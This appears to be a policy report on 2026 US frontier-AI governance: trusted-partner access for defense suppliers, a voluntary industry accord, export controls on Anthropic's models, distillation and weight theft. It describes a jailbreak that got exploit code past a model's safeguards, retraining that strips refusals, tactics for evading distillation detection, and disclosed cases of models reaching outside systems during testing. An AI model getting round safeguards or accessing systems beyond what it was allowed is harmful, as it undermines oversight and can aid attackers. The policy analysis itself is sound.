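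The developer could vet a company by checking that it exists, that the applicants work there and that it has sensible security. It would be much harder for the developer to find out who ultimately owns the company or whether a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of its engineers. The government is better at that, but it may never have investigated the company. A supplier that does no classified work usually has no security clearance as a company, and the Department of Defense cannot name many of its lower-tier suppliers. The prime contractor knows the company best and could vouch for it, but has a conflict of interest because it needs the company's parts.

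The company gains only what a restricted model can do beyond a generally available one. For its office network, the difference may be small. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the AI-assisted attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026 exploited no new weaknesses, so installing updates and improving passwords would probably help more than a restricted model. The restricted model would be most useful for the control software, which few outsiders have ever examined and no large software company will repair. An ordinary model may also refuse to test whether a suspected flaw in that software can be exploited.

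A company with early access to a model has to protect its account, the source code it sends to the model, and the results. It can protect the account by limiting it to a few named employees and requiring a physical security key to log in. The source code may count as controlled unclassified information and therefore need an approved service. The results are sensitive because they can reveal flaws that have not yet been fixed. Suppose the model finds three serious flaws in a controller that is already flying in 300 aircraft. Writing, testing and certifying a repair could take months, and until then anyone who obtained the list of flaws could use it to attack those aircraft, so a supplier that finds flaws faster than it can fix them may become a more attractive target.

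Each approved organization also gives an attacker another chance to reach the model. If every organization has the same independent chance *p* of losing control of its account in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* organizations does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of compromised accounts is *np*. Taking *p* as 1 percent, purely for illustration, gives:

| Organizations with access | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Expected compromises | Days of hostile use if the developer notices after 10 days | Days of hostile use if it notices after one day |
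|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 99% | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 50 | 500 | 50 |

The developer has a fair chance of getting through a year without a leak if 50 organizations have access, but almost none if 500 do. Beyond that point, rejecting one more small supplier hardly changes the chance that somebody gets in, though it still reduces the expected number of compromises by 0.01 a year.

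The last two columns suggest that the developer's effort would be better spent on noticing misuse sooner. If it noticed misuse in one day instead of ten, it could serve ten times as many organizations for the same amount of hostile use. It could notice misuse sooner by limiting each account to what the user needs. The fuel-pump company has no reason to scan a foreign telephone network, so a sudden attempt to do so from its account would be easy to spot.

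The real figures would be less tidy. Small suppliers probably lose control of their accounts more often than large ones, because they have fewer security staff. The risks are also correlated, since one break-in at a shared login service could expose hundreds of customers. A skilled attacker might need only a few hours to do serious harm, especially with a model that can break into a network in an afternoon.

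The calculation applies only to hosted access. If a partner held the weights on its own network, a single theft could not be undone. A developer might reasonably approve thousands of hosted users but allow no more than a handful of organizations to hold a copy.

The fuel-pump company might not need its own account. A security company or government agency could run the model, scan the control software and send back the results, and the order directs CISA to expand federal cybersecurity services that use AI. One service with one approved account could serve 500 suppliers, which would remove almost all the extra logins. But the service would also hold records of all 500 suppliers' unrepaired flaws in one place, so it would need exceptionally good security. It still seems the better option for companies with few technical staff, because they would also get help understanding the results.

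### The order and accord of September 29, 2026

Trump signed two documents about AI on September 29. One, the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, which the White House's summary gives as the order's purpose. Agencies may rename things as a result, but the accounts published that day describe no new testing or access rules in the order.

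The other document was an agreement with six companies, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Their leaders signed it personally, among them Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

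- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
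- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached outside systems during testing, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Usefully, the accord mentions biological and chemical threats, which Executive Order 14409 does not. But none of its four layers gives the government access to a model or a say in its release, and none includes guidance on how a company should decide who may use a restricted model. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

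Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This matters for the external audit because an auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" may find that a weak control is working exactly as the company intended. To make the audit more useful, the companies would have to agree on what the controls should achieve, such as how quickly they must detect a compromised account.

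Still, the accord could have some effect. A company that has publicly promised an independent audit will find it awkward to skip it, and a board committee that receives a written warning cannot later claim it did not know. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not name possible members. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

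### Whether the system amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now acts like a licensing authority by setting the standard a model must meet, influencing who gets the model early, and deciding when the public can have it. The think tank says these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. It notes that the export restrictions on Anthropic came less than two weeks after the order had denied any intention to require licenses.

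A company that needs a license commits an offense if it acts without one, whereas OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.6 on June 26 without violating Executive Order 14409. But a company may see little difference between a legal requirement and a request from a government that has just taken a competitor's models off the market. OpenAI agreed to the request, so its case cannot show what would have happened if it had refused. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a developer releasing a covered model over the government's objection without consequences.

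An informal system can be worse than a formal one for the people affected. A license applicant can normally read the criteria, get a decision with reasons, and appeal. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a supplier turned down as a trusted partner could not rely on it in court. The supplier might also never learn whether the developer or the government had rejected it. If a developer agrees to a delay, there may be no official decision for a judge to review.

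Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples in which the administration grants early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee, or holds back one company's model while allowing a competitor's. Just Security is more concerned about the industry, arguing that the leading developers have reasons to welcome a system that lets them help write the rules and choose who is included, while smaller companies struggle to catch up.

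There is much less evidence that these warnings have come true. The Straits Times reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation would be a reason for suspicion if OpenAI had received easier treatment. Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, had its models removed from public access, while OpenAI waited only 12 days. But the two cases involved different models, and the government delayed OpenAI's launch despite the donation. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

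The administration's supporters can point to its speed. Anthropic announced Mythos's abilities in April, and by early August the government had an order, a benchmark process and a framework. Congress would probably have taken much longer to pass a law, and several generations of models could have come out while it debated. BGR calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point", though it doesn't defend every detail. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, speaking at the September event, praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) likewise presents the June order as part of the administration's effort to remove burdensome rules.

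The need for speed is a good argument for relying on the order in its first few months. That argument weakens over time, because Congress could by now have begun to provide what the order lacks. It also depends on defenders using their head start. The best evidence that they did would be a count of the flaws that trusted partners found and repaired before each release, which the government could publish without naming the flaws.

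The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would turn some of the current informal pressure into legal power. Companies might dislike that, but they would know the limits of the power and could challenge its use. The administration could fix part of the problem sooner by publishing the criteria for trusted partners and naming an office that accepts applications. Those steps would probably make more difference to the fuel-pump company than a new statute.

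## Export controls on models and their weights

The Commerce Department relied on export law when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models on June 12, 2026. Export law governs goods and technical information that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Its rules fit a copied file of model weights fairly well but a chatbot on a website badly.

### What counts as an export

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods, software and technology, including many with military uses. The State Department controls most weapons under separate rules. Under BIS's *Part 734*, almost every item in the United States is "subject to" the regulations, but an exporter needs a license only if another provision requires one. The regulations generally exclude published software and information, so they probably don't cover model weights that a developer posts for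 anyone to download.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export in two ways that matter for AI. The more familiar is sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner", which would include copying weights to a server in Poland or flying there with them on a disk.

The other is the "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person there. Foreign persons include people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. If an employee at an Ohio factory shows a controlled design on a screen to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the company has exported the design to India, even though nothing has left the building. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, a release can be an inspection that reveals the technology, or a spoken or written exchange of it. Defense contractors have dealt with such rules for decades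 by recording their employees' nationalities and limiting which files each employee can open.

A developer that gives a foreign employee a copy of its weights has probably made a deemed export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself.

Export controls are harder to apply to customers who use a model remotely. When a user in Toronto types a question, a computer in Virginia works out the answer, and the user never receives the weights or the source code. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The House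 probably would not have passed the bill if BIS already had this power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument Commerce could make, that access amounts to a release because a rival can train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it. The comparison between object code and a model's answers is good but not decisive, because BIS wrote the exclusion for object code into its regulations and has written nothing similar about a model's answers.

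Rozenshtein suggests that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. If a model gave a foreign engineer unpublished details needed to make a controlled missile part, that answer might need a license. This theory most directly addresses the worry about weapons help. But it would more easily justify blocking particular answers than closing a whole model, and a developer cannot list in advance everything its model might write.

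### The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights

BIS issued the first US export control on model weights on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the threshold BIS had proposed for its reporting rule four months earlier. It did not address remote access. BIS would generally have reviewed license applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if it used advanced chips subject to US export rules.

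According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, an exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export closed weights without a license to any country not under an arms embargo. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) required secure storage for weights that such companies held outside the allied countries. An operator there had to calculate how quickly data could leave through every connection that could reach the weights. If an entire model could leak through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a hypothetical one-terabyte model, this restriction would apply to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slow even for a home internet connection.

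BIS exempted open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption makes sense because a foreign military has little reason to steal a model if it can download a better one. Mondaq's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* attributes the exemption for open models to the government's assessment of their risks and benefits at the time.

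BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the agency's general reasons for the controls. BIS considered the controls necessary for national security and foreign policy, and wanted to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models. It also wanted to make exports easier to places that raised no such concerns.

The exemption for weaker models would have let any developer, including a Chinese one, loosen the American control by publishing a strong model. The compute threshold would also miss many frontier models today. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fall below it. Still, the rule distinguished between allies and adversaries, and between holding a model and using one. Commerce made neither distinction in its letter to Anthropic.

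On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce it. BIS also promised to formalize the rescission through a regulation and to issue a replacement rule. In June 2026 Mayer Brown still described the administration's policy as non-enforcement, so BIS may never have formally rescinded the rule.

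### The restrictions of June 2026

The government did not publish the letters that imposed and then removed the restrictions on Anthropic, but reporters and lawyers have quoted from copies. The wording of the first letter comes mainly from News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, and from Freifeld, a Reuters reporter who saw a copy. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the third. Anthropic gave its own account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

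| Date (Eastern time) | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners | Anthropic |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring licenses for both models | Anthropic; copies seen by Bloomberg and Reuters |
| By about midnight | Anthropic has disabled both models for everyone | Anthropic; news reports that night |
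| June 26 | Lutnick drops the license requirement for Mythos 5 for listed organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | Copy seen by Axios |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | Anthropic; letter quoted by Spencer Fane |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 stays limited to approved organizations | Anthropic |

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS can send privately to tell a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

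The restriction formally applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at once, so it cut off access for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The shutdown took less than seven hours. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is timestamped 12:12 a.m. The law firms Spencer Fane and HSF Kramer put the deadline at about 90 minutes, but Anthropic says in its statements only that the order took effect immediately.

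### The stated danger

Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models or obtain them through diversion. His warning repeats the regulation he cited almost word for word, and neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic found specific facts in the letter to support it.

The facts at issue came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computers. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a "jailbreak", and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said this enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness",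 according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It tested eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the restrictions did not keep that ability from the Chinese military. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter on June 14. The government could still have worried that someone would extend the technique to the model's stronger abilities, and it could reasonably have wanted the model offline while it checked. But it published no evidence that anyone had extended the technique in this way.

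Kessler gave the fullest official explanation to a House committee in July. When members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account of their opinion is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter.

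### Terms of the models' return

To get its models back, Anthropic had to train a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so it inconveniences every user to some extent.

According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's last letter lists three commitments: Anthropic will look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce can restore the license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for this decision and no appeal procedure. The government had just denied any intention to license models, but Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5",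 according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

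Neither fits easily. The first concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave him some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent". On the second, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review, but argued that a letter of this kind did not need one.

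Both provisions also apply only if there is an export, and whether remote access counts as one is unsettled. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, raised the question in a lawsuit on June 23. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave judges a reason not to decide it.

Treasury's sanctions law may be a better fit for services, since its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based ones. But that law protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Congress could settle the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act or a similar bill. BIS could also use its existing powers to publish temporary technical criteria in a holding category of its control list, as Mayer Brown suggests. Developers would then at least know which models concerned the government.

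### Effects on allies, foreign staff and American suppliers

A parts maker in Kansas with only American employees lost access to Fable 5 on the same night as one in Munich. The letter did not prohibit the Kansas company from using the model, but the law did not help it once Anthropic closed the service.

The damage to American defense work was probably modest, largely because the Department of Defense happened to have labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, so contractors already had reason to keep Claude out of defense contracts. Anyone who still used it could switch to an older Claude model. A similar letter to OpenAI or Google could do more harm, because the Department uses their models on GenAI.mil. Work on a closed network should be safer, because the developer cannot reach the model's weights to switch them off.

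Kessler also told the committee that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. The Defense Department therefore has no guaranteed chance to warn BIS that a control would cut off its suppliers. In this case Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions, but he might have objected if the model had come from a supplier he relied on.

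A contractor can fairly easily block a foreign employee from a chatbot, but it may not know that its code editor sends her requests to the same model. Some software switches to the newest model automatically, so a company could start using a controlled one without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to trace these indirect connections and find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can use them. Prime contractors already have staff who track access to technical drawings in this way, but a small supplier may have to ask its software vendors about the connections, and they may not know either.

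The second letter eased this problem for the few organizations on Lutnick's list by covering their foreign employees, so an approved company did not have to divide its security team by nationality. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the listed organizations only as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any defense manufacturers.

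Allied companies fared worst. A British company could have used an American model online under the Diffusion Rule and, with enough security, held its weights, but the June 12 letter gave it the same legal status as a Russian intelligence officer. Axios reported that the loss of access had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, though it gave no examples. On June 30, after Commerce had lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

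Export controls on models matter to the US military because foreign companies make parts for aircraft such as the F-35. If the controls keep a foreign supplier from using the best available model to find flaws in its software, an attacker may reach the aircraft through that supplier's part, even if American suppliers can use the model.

Another control might exempt American users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If developers can sort users by nationality, they could cut off a company in Munich without cutting off one in Kansas. Officials might then find such controls easier to impose, because fewer American voters and companies would complain.

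### Protecting a lead or losing customers

The case for controls is that some models can do things adversaries' models cannot, which is probably why state-linked hackers took the risk of using Claude. Stolen weights would be even more useful to them, and delaying adversaries' access even briefly can help defenders. Kessler also argued that controls give the government bargaining power. He told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

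These are good reasons to control the weights of the strongest closed models, but much weaker reasons to impose a nationality test on a website. The hackers Anthropic caught had lied about what they were doing, and people who lie about their purpose will also lie about their nationality, so the test would mostly stop honest foreigners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls only work where physical chokepoints exist. This goes a little too far, since the developer's own servers are an excellent chokepoint for a hosted model, but it is difficult to know who the users are.

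Critics also fear that the controls will send foreign buyers to China. RANE, a risk intelligence company, argued that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had created an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models that was far more damaging than anything his own administration had attempted (PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026)). Khan has an interest in that comparison, but BIS had made a similar argument in 2025, when it complained that the Diffusion Rule insulted dozens of friendly countries. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, cut off all of those countries thirteen months later.

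None of these critics gives figures for customers who switched to Chinese models because of the shutdown, and 18 days may have been too short for many to do so. A longer-term shift is more plausible. A factory manager in Munich who builds a process around a hosted American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it. The US government cannot switch off a Chinese open-weight model running on the factory's own computers, so the manager might keep one as a backup even if the American model is better. If the backup works well enough, the manager could end up using it as the main system.

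Defense suppliers have less freedom to do this, because their customers may not accept Chinese software in weapons work. An allied supplier could lose access to the American model and have no permitted substitute. The government could avoid much of this problem by exempting companies in allied countries, as the Diffusion Rule did, and by giving advance notice except in a real emergency.

### China's proposed controls

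Buyers who turn to China may face export controls there too. On October 16, 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and one aim was to prevent misuse. Exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

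| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, plus advanced chips | Two named models | 23 technologies |
| Foreigners' use over the internet | Allowed | Needs a license | Allowed |
| Open models | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
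| Form | Public rule, with 120 days to comply with most of it | Private letter, effective at once | Public proposal, with registration in the meantime |
| Outcome | BIS announced its rescission before companies had to comply | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days | Not final |

China's draft is much closer to the Diffusion Rule than to Lutnick's letter. Both governments distinguished between letting foreigners use a model and letting them have a copy of it, which is the distinction export law handles best.

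The American and Chinese approaches differ on open models. BIS did not apply its rule to anyone who chose to publish weights. China would exempt what is already public, but "simplified licensing" implies that a developer might need some form of permission for a new open release that involves a listed technology. If Beijing were strict about granting it, fewer of the free models that make American restrictions easy to evade might be released. That would hurt Chinese companies, which have won users abroad by giving good models away, so Beijing has a strong reason to be lenient. The manager in Munich could keep using any model already on the factory's computers, but could not be sure of getting the next version.

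## Distillation, theft and open models

Even when a restriction on who may use a model is well enforced, an adversary has other ways to get much of the model's capability. It can collect the model's answers through false accounts or resellers and train its own model on them, steal the weights, or wait for someone to publish an open-weight model that is about as good. The value of most restrictions therefore depends on how long the adversary would have to wait.

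### What one model can learn from another's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, such as programs that do not run. It then trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a question *x* and an answer consisting of tokens (word fragments) *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training reduces this quantity:

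loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote, given the question and the earlier tokens. The loss falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's text. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can train the student more efficiently, because they can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. A customer of a hosted service normally sees only the text, and companies usually hide most of the reasoning a model produces before its answer.

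Distillation can use a small number of examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

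Distillation works best when an answer shows the method and someone can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition after training on R1's worked answers. A model of the same size trained by trial and error solved 47 percent.

Distillation works much less well for knowledge and for subjects not covered by the questions put to the original model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the small models' answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned its style and had barely improved on tasks that the training examples hardly covered.

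Estimates of distillation's cost can also mislead by leaving out the cost of the starting model. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. But the Stanford researchers started from Llama and trained it on an OpenAI model's answers, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. A Chinese developer likewise needs a strong model of its own, and the chips to train it, before an American model's answers can help much.

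Distillation is also limited as a source of weapons help, because a distiller can collect only what the teacher writes. A hosted model that refuses questions about pathogens supplies no answers about them to train on. But a student that learns to write and debug ordinary software also gets better at attacking it, even if the teacher refuses to help with attacks. The student also does not automatically learn to refuse. In an April 2026 memorandum, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillers could "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

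### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly collected billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models.

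The agencies also described how the companies avoided detection, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The companies opened fraudulent accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying information. They got around geographic restrictions with help from a gray market of relay services known as "transfer stations". When a developer blocked one route, operators switched automatically to another. Some prompts asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover the reasoning that developers hide.

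The skills CyberScoop lists include reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision and writing. None is specific to weapons, but the Chinese military has sought several of these companies' models for its own networks.

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but had made no concrete commitments.

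This defense has some force. Distillation is legal, and the three agencies accept that companies also do it legitimately. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. But those developers use models that Chinese companies chose to publish. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors, and a company that opens accounts under false names presumably knows this.

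People disagree more about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress.

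American companies can count suspicious requests, but they cannot tell how much the answers contributed to a finished model. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, though a small set of good examples late in training can matter far more than its size suggests. The timing of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence against the American official's view. Moonshot published the model's weights 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, whose overall score Kimi matched. That left little time to collect Claude's answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot may have distilled earlier models, but it probably did much of the work itself.

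Better evidence of how much Chinese models depend on distillation may come if American companies get better at blocking it. Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up in that case, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Chinese models then fall further behind, distillation was important to them.

The agencies suggested that developers counter distillation by subtly altering the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, but this could hurt American users. The Next Web objects that every mistaken suspicion leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers without knowing it. A small parts maker that reaches a model through a reseller and sends thousands of similar engineering questions could look a lot like a distiller. Refusing its requests would inconvenience it, but a subtly wrong stress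 calculation could end up in an aircraft. For engineering questions, developers would do better to slow down or block a suspicious account openly.

### Theft of model weights

An adversary who steals the weights gets the whole model and escapes the developer's filters, logs and account checks. The model's trained refusals remain, but a little retraining can usually remove them. The thief can also test any number of prompts unnoticed, which makes it easier to find ones that defeat the hosted version.

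Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes, and the copy would fit on a portable drive. The developer may not notice for a long time, if ever.

The thief still needs a lot of chips to run the model for many users, and needs chips and skilled engineers to train a successor. The thief also has to steal again to get the next version. Restrictions on chips therefore remain somewhat useful after a theft, but restrictions on accounts become nearly useless for that model.

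People with authorized access can be as much of a problem as foreign hackers. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the first version of Llama, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 a Mistral model leaked through an employee of one of the French company's early-access customers. In a more serious case mentioned by Axios, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Those files concerned chips and data centers, not model weights.

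In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research institute RAND proposed five levels of protection, each designed to stop most attempts by a more capable attacker:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional hackers who attack whatever looks easy.
- Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
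- Level 5 should stop operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND's recommendations include keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the model. It expected protection against the most capable states to require much more investment over several years. Level 5, the hardest to reach, is the relevant standard for the strongest American models because they are an obvious priority for foreign intelligence services.

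Military use makes model weights harder to protect from theft. Putting a copy on a closed government network reduces the risk of remote attack on that copy, but adds another place where an insider could steal the weights. If the Department of Defense wants eight companies' models on several networks, it has to guard dozens of copies at least as well as the developers guard theirs.

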